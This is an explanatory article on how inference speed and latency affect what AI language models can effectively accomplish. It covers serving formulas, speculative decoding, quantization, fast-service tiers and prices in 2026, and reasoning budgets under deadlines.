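# Inference speed and latency as a source of effective AI capability

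## What inference speed is and when it counts as capability

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output, and inference speed is how quickly the output comes. For large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, more speed usually just means that the same answer arrives sooner. On some tasks, though, the same model succeeds when it runs fast and fails when it runs slowly, because a deadline passes or the situation changes before it finishes. On those tasks, speed is part of the system's capability. Distinguishing the two cases requires a few definitions, most of them borrowed from the engineers who run these systems.

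### From request to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. It handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it can process all the prompt's tokens at the same time. During decoding, it writes its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on every token before it. Each decoding step also requires reading all the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) from memory, as Gaikwad (2026) explains in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a draft vocabulary for the field.

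Three quantities describe the wait. Time to first token is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first piece of output; it includes the network, any queue and the prefill. Generation speed is the number of output tokens per second for a single request. Latency is the total time from a request or event to the system's usable response. The formulas in NVIDIA's *Metrics*, a page of definitions from the chip maker, tie them together:

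latency = time to first token + (output tokens − 1) ÷ generation speed

Most leading models now also generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem before answering. The user may never see these tokens, but they take as long to generate as any others.

Whether generation speed matters depends on how much the model has to write. If the first token arrives after 1 second, and the model writes 1,500 reasoning tokens and then a 500-token answer at 50 tokens per second, the latency is 41 seconds, and the user waits 31 seconds for the answer to begin. At 250 tokens per second, the latency is 9 seconds. A ten-token reply with no reasoning and the same initial delay takes 1.18 seconds at the lower speed and 1.04 at the higher, a difference hardly anyone would notice, because nearly all of the wait comes before the first token.

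That amount can vary enormously. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, from a company that benchmarks AI models, has figures for an OpenAI model released in September 2026 and since replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra. The user can set how hard the model reasons. Its output speed barely changes between settings, while the wait for the first token of the actual answer grows by a factor of 65:

| Reasoning effort | Output speed (tokens/s) | Wait for first answer token (s) | Score on the company's Intelligence Index |
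|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 3.07 | 43 |
| Medium | 46 | 5.91 | 52 |
| High | 48 | 36.70 | 55 |
| Extra high | 47 | 96.50 | 55 |
| Max | 45 | 200.35 | 57 |

Published speed figures may not be comparable because, as Gaikwad points out, "throughput", "latency" and "tokens per second" mean different things in different places. In the November 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, output speed covers the full duration of a request, including the wait for the first token. NVIDIA's measure of the time between tokens excludes that wait. Including it lowers the speed of the 2,000-token request above only from 50 tokens per second to 49, but lowers the speed of the ten-token reply from 50 to 8.5.

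### Why a thousand copies do not finish sooner

Throughput is the total output per second across all the requests a system serves at once. It can rise while each reply stays slow or gets slower. According to NVIDIA, as more requests run at the same time, throughput usually rises until the chips reach capacity, and each user receives output more slowly.

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* measures this tradeoff for an openly available reasoning model on a recent NVIDIA chip. When each user receives 30 tokens per second, one chip handles 2,207 tokens per second in total. Raising each user's speed to 200 tokens per second cuts that total to 592.

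This is because a single read of the weights from memory can produce the next token for many requests, so requests grouped into a batch can share one read instead of each needing its own. Erdil (2025) works out the simplest case, with one chip and short prompts, in *Inference economics of language models*. Up to a certain batch size, extra requests delay no one, because the chip can do their arithmetic while the weights are loading. Beyond that size, extra requests delay every token in the batch, and an operator does better to send them to another machine running its own copy of the model. The new copy adds throughput but doesn't speed up the requests already running on the old one.

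If a hard question takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, a model generating 50 tokens per second needs 400 seconds to answer it. One copy would need more than four and a half days to work through a thousand such questions in turn, while a thousand copies running in parallel would need 400 seconds. More copies would not shorten the wait for any one answer, because each token in a chain of thought depends on the tokens before it, so copies cannot divide the chain among themselves. Copies do help with a single question if it splits into independent parts or if several separate attempts are worth comparing, but each part or attempt must still be generated in sequence.

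### Effective capability and paused performance

A test score normally measures what a model gets right with no time limit. Effective capability is more useful to someone who needs a result. It is the chance that a system completes a given task by a given time and at a given cost, so the same model's effective capability at a task can change with the deadline or budget.

Paused performance is how well a system does when its environment pauses while it thinks. Most tests of AI agents (models that can take actions, such as clicking or running a program, as well as write text) measure this, usually without comment. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, compare the standard test loop with a live one. In the standard loop, the test program gives the agent an observation, waits for it to finish thinking, carries out its action and then moves the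 environment forward. In the live loop, the environment moves forward at a fixed rate, whether or not the agent has finished thinking. If the agent has no action ready, the program applies a default one, such as continuing in the same direction.

The same model can score very differently in the two loops. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra play 100 small visual games. The model passed 9% of them live and 75% when the game froze between its observation and its action. Neither figure is the model's real ability, because the 75% measures what it can work out from the screen and the 9% measures what a person would get by running it on a live game.

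Some developers and evaluators have started to publish time alongside scores. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The practical gap is probably wider than those seven points for a job due within an hour, since the older model's average run takes longer than that. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* also sets out a cost and a time per task to accompany the company's scores, though it estimates the time from token counts and typical speeds instead of timing the test itself. These figures are all averages, so they don't give the chance of success by a particular deadline, which requires the full distribution of finishing times.

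### When speed adds capability

Suppose a result that arrives after L seconds is worth V(L). If the result stays the same, cutting the latency from L₁ to L₂ gains V(L₂) − V(L₁), which is zero when V is flat between L₁ and L₂. So speed adds capability only where a late result is worth less and the system is not already fast enough.

In the live loop, an agent is fast enough once it always finishes thinking before the environment's next update, and making it even faster changes nothing. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that updates at a fixed interval and moves on without the agent if no action is ready. The paper notes that with a long enough interval, the live loop becomes the ordinary paused one.

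When a model writes for a human reader, extra speed is useful only up to the rate at which the person can read. *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's model by the research institute Epoch AI, says that 10 tokens per second was considered good enough a few years ago because it matched reading speed. Alderson, a software developer writing in 2026, says he can follow at most about 100 tokens per second, and only by skimming. Reading speed matters little when a model writes thousands of reasoning tokens that nobody reads, which is why Epoch AI calls the old standard obsolete.

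A system that meets its deadline can still be too slow if it had to skip useful reasoning to do so. A faster model can use the time it saves to reason more instead of answering sooner.

A firm might start summarizing 10,000 contracts at six in the evening for staff who arrive at eight the next morning. If each contract takes 41 seconds, like the request above, ten copies of the model running in parallel finish in about eleven and a half hours. Ten copies of a model that took only 9 seconds per contract would finish before nine in the evening, but the extra speed adds no capability because nobody needs the summaries until morning. The faster model might let the firm use two copies instead of ten and so save on hardware. If the summaries were due by eight in the evening, the firm could run about sixty copies of the slower model. The latency of a single request would start to matter only if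 the whole job were due in about the 41 seconds one contract takes.

When a hard question must be answered within thirty seconds, a faster model can give a better answer, as GPT-6 Astra's figures roughly illustrate. The model starts answering after about 6 seconds at medium effort and nearly 37 at high effort. High effort is therefore too slow, and the user has to settle for medium, which scores 52 on the index instead of 55. If the model ran twice as fast, and the whole wait shrank in proportion, high effort would start answering at about 18 seconds and fit. Extra high effort would need more than three times the original speed and scores no better than high, while max effort scores 57 but would need nearly seven times the original speed. (The index consists of longer tasks than the requests used to measure the waiting times, so the scores only stand in for the quality of the answer.) Speed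 adds capability here in steps, and only as long as more thinking improves the answer.

The third case is a game from Aggarwal and Welleck in which the player enters a code on an on-screen keyboard that keeps rotating. The agent receives a screenshot, picks the right key and clicks where the screenshot showed it. Agents often take more than ten seconds per action, and by then the key has moved. Aggarwal and Welleck define a task as requiring real-time interaction if the agent has to act on what it has just seen, and the scene can change before the action takes effect in ways that make the action less useful. A late answer to the thirty-second question is still correct, but a late click here misses the key, and running a thousand copies of the agent on the same old screenshot wouldn't help because they would all click in the same wrong place.

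How fast an agent must be depends on the motion. If a key is 60 pixels wide and drifts at 30 pixels per second, a click aimed at its centre lands only if it comes within one second. An agent that cuts its delay from ten seconds to two will still miss, but cutting it further to just under one second lets it complete the task. A slow agent could still hit a key that moves predictably by aiming ahead of it. Aggarwal and Welleck tried to prevent this by having auditing agents look for repeating motion that would let a player compute the solution in advance.

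### Speed and price

Speed gains and price cuts are often announced together, and they are easy to confuse because both let a user get more done. SemiAnalysis gives a case where only the price changes. Serving DeepSeek R1 at 50 tokens per second per user costs $0.47 per million tokens if the operator rents the chip at $3.00 an hour, and $0.35 if the rent is $2.26. The chip, software and model are the same, and replies take just as long even though the tokens are about a quarter cheaper.

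Cheaper tokens raise effective capability where the budget was the obstacle, since the same money buys more copies or longer reasoning. They would help the contract firm, but they would not make the answer to the thirty-second question arrive any sooner. On a given chip, faster service costs more per token. In the same measurements, going from 30 to 200 tokens per second per user raises the cost per million tokens from $0.28 to $1.06. AI companies therefore sell faster service as a separate, more expensive tier.

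## How models are made to answer faster, and what sets the limit

Reading the weights from memory for each token usually takes a chip far longer than the arithmetic that turns them into a prediction. Erdil combines the two in a formula for a model on a single chip with short prompts:

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

N is the number of parameters, or weights, and p is the number of bytes each one occupies. B is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can fetch per second. C is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, and b is the batch size. The factor of 2 appears because each parameter takes part in a multiplication and an addition. Only the larger term matters because the chip can fetch and calculate at the same time.

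Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, which fill 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models), can read about 3.3 terabytes per second from its memory. Reading all the parameters once, as each token requires, takes 4.8 milliseconds, so a single H100 can't generate more than about 206 tokens per second for one user. The arithmetic for one token is 16 billion operations, which take 0.016 milliseconds at the H100's rated peak of roughly a quadrillion per second. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their number would not speed up the reply.

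Real systems fall somewhat short of this bound. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) calculates a bound of 316 items per second for a small model with 1.48 billion parameters on a single graphics card. The measured peak was 200 items per second, about 63% of the bound, with the rest lost to attention over earlier tokens and the overhead of starting each operation.

The idle arithmetic lets a batch of requests share each read without delay, up to the size at which the two terms in Erdil's formula are equal. That size is p × C ÷ 2B, or about 300 requests for the H100. With short prompts, a smaller batch makes each token more expensive but no faster. With long prompts, the chip also has to read a stored record of the earlier text for every request in the batch, so a smaller batch gives each user faster but more expensive tokens. This gives operators a reason to sell speed separately. They face a similar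 trade-off when they spread one model over several chips.

### Why more chips stop helping

If several chips share the weights, each has less to read. The chips must then combine their partial results before any of them can continue, and they must do this several times in each of the model's layers, the successive blocks of calculation that every token passes through. Erdil's simplified formula for n chips with full batches is:

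time per token = L × r × 2t × (√n − 1) + p × N ÷ (n × B)

L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, and t the delay in passing a message from one chip to the next. Adding chips shrinks the reading time on the right but lengthens the exchanges on the left. For Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and a delay of one microsecond, the formula gives these figures on H100s:

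| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second | Cost per token (one chip = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 24 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 | 14.6 |

(The first row is hypothetical, because the weights take up 140 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80.)

Running the model on eight chips gives two thirds of its top speed and raises the cost per token by about a fifth. The last third of the speed is expensive, and adding chips beyond about 26 makes the model slower.

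A network that carries more data per second wouldn't help much either, because the messages are so small that nearly all of the delay is a fixed amount per exchange. By Erdil's figures, one NVIDIA protocol needs 30 microseconds to combine even a single byte across the GPUs in one machine. At that rate, the 320 exchanges per token would take 9.6 milliseconds, more than twice the table's total for 26 chips, so the table is somewhat optimistic. Without these delays, an operator could keep adding chips and quadruple the speed for every doubling of the cost.

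At the best number of chips, the formula comes down to roughly:

shortest time per token ≈ 3 × (L × r × t)^(2/3) × (p × N ÷ B)^(1/3)

Speed therefore rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. A chip with twice the bandwidth generates tokens about 26% faster, and doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. A higher parameter count alone would reduce speed by its cube root, but larger models usually also have more layers, which slows them further. Overall, speed falls roughly with the square root of the parameter count, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed.

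A quick check against Erdil's 2024 data supports the square-root rule. The fastest GPU service in the data ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second. Llama 3 70B is 8.75 times as large, so the rule predicts 135 tokens per second, and the same provider ran it at about 150. Erdil describes both rules as far from exact and useful mainly for estimating orders of magnitude. Both are for dense models, in which every weight is used to produce every token.

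Model designers can reduce the number of exchanges. In Google's PaLM models, the two main parts of each layer run side by side instead of one after the other, which can cut the exchanges per layer from four to two. According to the formula, that would raise the top speed of a 70-billion-parameter model from 235 tokens per second to about 360. Developers fix the layer design before training, so this option is for new models.

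### Faster generation with the same output

Speculative decoding produces several tokens from one read of the large model's weights. vLLM (2026), a blog post from an open-source project for serving models, illustrates it with the prompt "The weather today is". A small, fast draft model proposes the next four tokens, "sunny and warm outside". The large model then checks all four in a single pass, much as it processes a whole prompt at once. Its own choices match "sunny" and "and", but its third token is "clear" instead of "warm". The system keeps the two matching tokens, replaces "warm" with "clear" and discards "outside", so one pass yields three tokens instead of one.

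The result is what the large model would have written alone. When tokens are drawn at random from a probability distribution, as chatbots often do, this means that each token keeps the probability the large model gave it. Suppose the draft model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p. The system accepts a proposed token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least as large as q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model gave less probability than the large model did, in proportion to the shortfall p − q. Accepted proposals then contribute the smaller of p and q to each token's probability, and replacements contribute the rest, so the total is exactly p.

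How much time this saves depends on how often the draft is right. If each proposed token has an independent chance a of being accepted, a four-token draft yields on average 1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ tokens per pass. That is 3.4 tokens when a is 0.8 and 1.9 when a is 0.5, before subtracting the time spent on drafting. A better draft model has more of its tokens accepted but takes longer to run. In vLLM's own tests, the gain varied with the drafting method, the length of the draft, the model and the workload. Erdil estimates that drafting can make large models up to twice as fast at no extra cost. Checking the draft uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, so drafting should help less where large batches already keep the arithmetic units busy.

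Better software can also speed up a model without changing its weights. Each operation on a GPU runs as a small program called a kernel, and starting a kernel takes a fixed amount of time, no matter how little work the kernel does. OpenAI used its own models to optimize the inference software behind one of its fast services, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026).

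A more radical option is to keep the weights on the processor. A GPU stores them in separate memory chips, and transferring them to the processor delays every token. Cerebras (2026), a chip company, makes a processor out of an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of memory spread among 900,000 cores, with a combined bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, more than 6,000 times that of an H100.

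The drawback is capacity, since a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would need at least 23 wafers. Cerebras puts a group of complete layers on each wafer, so each wafer only has to pass intermediate results to the next one once. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs this way at up to 750 tokens per second, or 1.3 milliseconds per token. A wafer can read its whole memory in about 2 microseconds, so even with fifty wafers in a row, reading would take only about 0.1 milliseconds. Most of the remaining time presumably goes to arithmetic and passing results between wafers, so reading memory is no longer the main limit.

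Cerebras describes the fast version of Sol as identical to the standard one in architecture, weights, precision, context configuration and reasoning settings. The items besides weights matter because models with identical weights can still produce different results. Willison (2026), a software developer, cites a benchmark in which the open model gpt-oss-120b performed inconsistently across the companies hosting it.

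### Faster generation from a different model

Other methods change the model and therefore its output. The mildest is lowering the precision of the weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35. On a single chip limited only by how fast it reads weights from memory, the model would run four times as fast. With the optimal number of chips, the cube root in Erdil's formula reduces the gain to about 1.6 times.

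Rounding weights so coarsely can damage the model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026), which describes a fast version of the Chinese company's trillion-parameter model, reports that using 4-bit weights throughout made the model worse at complex reasoning, logic and writing code. Xiaomi therefore used them only in the parts that tolerate rounding best, which also hold most of the parameters, and trained the model to work with the rounded values. Its overall benchmark results were then "essentially on par" with the original's. Similar benchmark results are a weaker assurance than the guarantee speculative decoding offers, since two models with similar averages can still fail on different questions.

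In a sparse model, or mixture of experts, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion per token, about 3%, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, a newsletter report. For a single request, the chips read roughly as many weights per token as they would for a dense model with 49 billion parameters. In a batch, different tokens need different experts, so part of that saving disappears. The model's listed speed is 78 tokens per second, which is good but far from the fastest. A model has to be trained as sparse, so an operator can't use this method to speed up an existing dense model.

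Xiaomi combined these methods to reach about 1,000 tokens per second on a single machine with eight ordinary GPUs. It needed more than one method because a trillion 4-bit weights occupy 500 gigabytes, and reading them all a thousand times per second would take roughly 500 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Eight H100s together have about 26. Xiaomi could only reach that speed because each token uses a fraction of the experts and speculative decoding confirms several tokens per pass. Its draft model also fills in a whole block of tokens at once instead of generating them one at a time.

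Diffusion language models apply that idea to the entire text. In the explanation that Willison quotes, the model starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them in parallel. The system keeps perhaps a tenth of the predictions, and the model predicts the remaining blanks again with those tokens in place. After ten rounds the passage is complete, whether it is 50 tokens long or 500. Each round takes more arithmetic than an ordinary decoding step, but GPUs have spare capacity for it.

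Willison timed Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens per second in 2025 and its open successor, DiffusionGemma, at 500 or more in June 2026. So far, these faster models have also been weaker. Google compared Gemini Diffusion with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models at the time. A diffusion model also has to be trained separately, so it can't be used to speed up an existing model.

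The oldest way to get faster answers is to use a smaller model. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI launched on Cerebras hardware in February 2026, soon ran at over 1,200 tokens per second, but it was a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Spark was much quicker, but he found the regular model's drawing "a lot better". The startup Taalas reached higher speeds by building a single model into a chip. The chip runs Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens per second with 3-bit and 6-bit weights, but a different model requires a different chip.

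### Speeds and prices in late 2026

During 2026, AI companies themselves began selling much faster versions of their leading models. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) introduced the 750-token-per-second version of GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of customers. It described this version as up to 14 times faster than Standard, which implies a Standard speed of about 54 tokens per second.

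GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast followed on 1 October, at up to eight times the standard speed. It runs on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, a later generation than the H100, so speed-ups of this size don't require wafer-sized chips. Anthropic's fast mode runs the same Claude model up to 2.5 times faster, in a configuration that favours speed over cost efficiency.

The price of a speed-up varies a great deal:

| Service | Introduced | Speed relative to standard | Price relative to standard |
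|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode | February 2026 | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed | June 2026 (two-week trial) | about 10 times | 3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | October 2026 | up to 8 times | 6 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 fast mode | November 2026 | up to 2.5 times | 2 times |

Anthropic's customers paid six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed in February, and twice the standard price by November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a million output tokens at $40 at standard speed and $80 in fast mode.

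OpenAI sells the same weights at several speeds. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Sol*, a listing in the software directory TrustList. A million output tokens from Astra cost $24 if the customer can wait up to eight hours, $28 for up to two hours, $40 at Standard speed, $80 in Fast mode and $120 in Ultrafast. The Ultrafast price will double to $240 in March 2027, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list. Because the model and tier will stay the same, the increase suggests that these prices reflect introductory discounts and scarcity as well as the cost of running the chips.

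Most of the advertised speeds are maximums, and measured speeds can be quite different. Artificial Analysis has listed the standard version of GPT-6 Astra at 45 tokens per second at max reasoning effort. The Korean edition of its page, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, lists 71, presumably from another date. Eight times the standard speed could therefore mean between 360 and 570 tokens per second. Astra's Fast mode costs double. Vercel, which routes requests to many AI providers, reports a median of 84 tokens per second for Fast mode on its customers' live traffic. That is 1.2 to 1.9 times the standard figures, though the measurement methods differ.

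According to the news digest AI := Driven (2026), Inception's diffusion model Mercury 2 was also slower than advertised, at around 655 tokens per second in independent tracking instead of 1,009. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, says Sol is 11 times faster than Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5 times faster than Opus 4.8 in fast mode. This compares Sol's maximum speed with speeds that Artificial Analysis measured for the other two, so it probably overstates the difference.

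Someone with a hard deadline also needs consistent speed, which the tiers don't guarantee. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* offers no latency guarantee for GPT-6 Astra and warns that a customer whose traffic rises too quickly may occasionally get Standard processing instead. Anthropic's fast mode drops to standard speed when a user reaches its rate limit.

Capacity is also short. In November, the chief executive of Cerebras said that demand for Ultrafast, which runs partly on the company's chips, far exceeded what was available and had led to usage limits, according to 新浪财经's *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026), a Chinese news flash. Cerebras hopes to get more output from each wafer by splitting the work with GPUs. The GPUs would process the prompt, which suits their high arithmetic capacity, and the wafers would only generate tokens. The company expects this to raise throughput fivefold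 at the same speed and planned to deploy it in the last quarter of 2026, according to 杨's *Cerebras电话会*, a report on its August earnings call.

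## More reasoning before a fixed deadline

Rearranging the latency formula gives, to within one token, the number of reasoning tokens that fit before a deadline:

reasoning budget = generation speed × (deadline − fixed delay) − answer tokens

Suppose a user needs a 500-token answer within 30 seconds, and the fixed delay (the time to first token) is 1 second. At 54 tokens per second, roughly the Standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model can generate 1,566 tokens in the remaining 29 seconds, which leaves 1,066 for reasoning. At Sol's top Ultrafast speed of 750 tokens per second, it can generate 21,750, which leaves 21,250 for reasoning.

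The speed rises 14-fold but the budget rises 20-fold, because the answer stays the same length. Writing it takes 9.3 seconds at the lower speed and 0.7 at the higher. The faster model therefore has 28.3 seconds for reasoning instead of 19.7, and it also reasons 14 times as fast. In general, making a model m times faster turns a budget of B tokens into m × B + (m − 1) × A, where A is the length of the answer. The second term matters most when the answer alone takes up much of the available time:

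| Deadline | Reasoning tokens at 54 per second | Reasoning tokens at 750 per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 94 | 7,750 | 82 |
| 30 seconds | 1,066 | 21,250 | 20 |
| 2 minutes | 5,926 | 88,750 | 15 |
| 10 minutes | 31,846 | 448,750 | 14 |

At 54 tokens per second, a deadline of 10 seconds or less leaves no room for reasoning at all.

*The Deadline Dividend* (2026), an unsigned essay favourable to Cerebras, uses the same formula but also subtracts the time the model spends on tools and on checking its answer. Rearranging the formula gives the speed-up needed for a larger token budget. To quadruple the 1,066 tokens, a model needs to be only three times as fast. A provider's cap on reply length can leave some of the available time unused. In one of the essay's examples, a service running at 1,790 tokens per second has a minute to answer but may generate only 40,960 tokens,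 so it would have to stop after about 24 seconds.

### What the extra tokens are worth

In 1988 Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that returns an answer whenever it is interrupted, usually a better one the longer it has run. Its performance profile is a curve of expected answer quality against computing time. If Q(t) is the expected quality after t seconds, a system running m times as fast reaches quality Q(m × t) in the same time. The speed-up therefore improves expected quality at a deadline T by Q(m × T) − Q(T), which is large where the curve is steep and zero where it is flat.

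For a reasoning model, the curve that matters is accuracy against reasoning tokens. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, measured how many tokens Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, generates on several kinds of problem when it may reason for up to about 32,000 tokens. The last two columns below convert the averages into seconds at the two speeds in the example, leaving out the initial delay:

| Problems | Accuracy | Average tokens | Seconds at 54 per second | Seconds at 750 per second |
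|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tasks | 100% | 5,800 | 107 | 8 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic multiple choice) | 82.9% | 10,300 | 191 | 14 |
| SuperGPQA (harder academic questions) | 59.0% | 15,600 | 289 | 21 |
| Competition mathematics | 68.1% | 26,900 | 498 | 36 |

At the lower speed, the average attempt at even the easiest of these tasks would miss a 30-second deadline by more than a minute. At the higher speed, the average attempt would miss it only on competition mathematics. Individual attempts varied widely, though. On 124 of the 279 competition problems, the model was still reasoning when it reached the 32,000-token limit.

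Some of those unfinished attempts would have succeeded with a higher token limit. Lorup's hard set contains 1,276 problems, including the competition problems and other difficult mathematics and science questions, and the limit cut off 213 of the attempts. When Lorup let those 213 continue to 80,000 tokens, the model solved 32 of them, about one in seven, which raised its score on the whole set by 2.5 percentage points.

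However, much of a model's reasoning is unnecessary. Lorup interrupted each attempt every 2,048 tokens and made the model state an answer. On the hard set, 54% of the reasoning came after the answer had stopped changing. It is hard to tell during an attempt whether the answer will change again. Stopping as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points.

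Training worked better. Lorup fine-tuned the model on its own shortest correct solutions. The resulting model, Concise-9B, used a third fewer tokens across 8,983 problems, and its accuracy was within a point of the original's. Under a deadline, this saving is about as useful as running the model 1.5 times as fast. The exception was again the hardest problems. With room for 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of these 1,276 problems than the original did, mostly in competition mathematics.

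Larger models on longer tasks also benefit greatly from extra reasoning on some tests and very little on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave leading models far more tokens than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though the sample had only twelve problems. On HealthBench, which grades replies to medical questions, raising it about 600-fold, from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, added only 0.3 points. At least with this way of testing, the extra reasoning a faster model could do before a deadline would have barely helped on HealthBench.

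Speed can decide whether budgets of this size are practical. Generating a million tokens takes about five hours at 54 tokens per second, while ten million take less than four hours at 750. (The real times would differ, because the study's totals also include text that the models read, which goes much faster than writing, and because tools take time to run.)

Measured accuracy can also keep rising because a model is allowed to submit many answers, which does not help someone who needs a single one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, McFadyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that accuracy peaks at about 16,000 reasoning tokens. In their own tests it kept rising, by about 12 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. But they allowed a model to submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any of them was right. Resubmitting added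 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and only 9 when it was not. Scoring just the first or last submission lowered the results on most of the benchmarks.

### When longer reasoning hurts

On some tasks, accuracy falls if the model reasons for too long. *SubTokenTest* (2026) tests whether models can handle the individual characters inside tokens, and sets the exact length of their reasoning. Accuracy improved up to 512 reasoning tokens, levelled off between 1,024 and 2,048, and then declined significantly. In the 30-second example, a model that used its whole budget would be in the range where accuracy levels off at the lower speed, and far into the range where it declines at the higher speed.

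A budget is only a maximum, so a model that stops when it is ready does not have to use all of it. Extra reasoning is more likely to do harm when a system forces the model to continue. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy under forced lengthening rises at first, but then the output becomes repetitive and accuracy drops. The extra reasoning can also overturn a correct answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks these "flip events" to measure when continuing helps and when it does harm.

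*Thinking Long, but Short* also reports that shorter answers are more accurate on average. That is weak evidence for cutting reasoning short, because models write more on problems that are hard for them. Lorup cites a study that found the same pattern among attempts at a single problem, but an attempt may be long because it went wrong early. Lorup's own test is better evidence about the effect of more time, because it extended the unfinished attempts and compared the results. It favours longer reasoning on hard problems.

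A different danger with a deadline is that the model has no answer when time runs out. In the games that Wen and colleagues used, a reasoning model cut off at its token limit usually produced no usable action. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0.01 out of 1 when cut off this way, while V3, which does not reason at length, scored 0.39.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, set the deadline in seconds. They gave each model three quarters of the time it normally took and a timer it could check, and counted late answers as wrong. GPT-5.1 finished only 34% of a set of mathematics problems in time. It got all of those right, but it had checked the timer on just 8% of the problems. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained to manage its time checked the timer on every problem and got 52% right, compared with 42% for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size.

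Later work on anytime algorithms distinguishes procedures that a user can interrupt without warning from "contract" procedures, which must be given the deadline before they start. A reasoning model is more or less interruptible if the system can force it to answer, as Lorup did. Ma and colleagues' training makes the model more like a contract procedure.

A smaller model can also fit more reasoning into the same time, but its reasoning is weaker. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, tested 30 models and found that the best size depends on the budget. Ma and colleagues saw the same in text adventure games, where faster models get more moves. In one game, with between 50 and 120 seconds to play, a model with 8 billion parameters beat versions with 14 and 32 billion. Models with 4 billion or fewer did worse, even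 though they were faster still. When the researchers added 50 seconds to each move, all the models got about the same number of moves, and the largest won.

### Ten slower copies or one faster one

Speed might be unnecessary if many copies of a slow model could work in parallel for the same 30 seconds. There are two common ways to combine their work. In majority voting, each copy attempts the problem separately and the system returns the most frequent answer. In best-of-n selection, a test or another model scores all n attempts and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

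If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of n is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten attempts that each succeed 10% of the time give a 65% chance of at least one success. Best-of-n selection achieves this only if the scoring always picks out a right answer. Voting needs no scoring but helps less. If each attempt is right 60% of the time and the wrong attempts all agree with one another, a vote among three is right 65% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 35% of the time. (Wrong answers that differ from one another split the opposing vote, which makes voting more effective.)

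In Lorup's results on 498 problems, a single attempt by Qwen3.5-9B was right 86.5% of the time, and a vote among four attempts was right 88.3% of the time. At least one of the four attempts was right on 91.9% of the problems, which is the score a perfect selector would reach.

Neither method helps when no copy has time to solve the problem. At 54 tokens per second, each copy in the 30-second example gets 1,066 reasoning tokens, however many copies there are. If the solution takes 10,000 tokens to work out, p is close to zero, and so is the chance that any copy succeeds.

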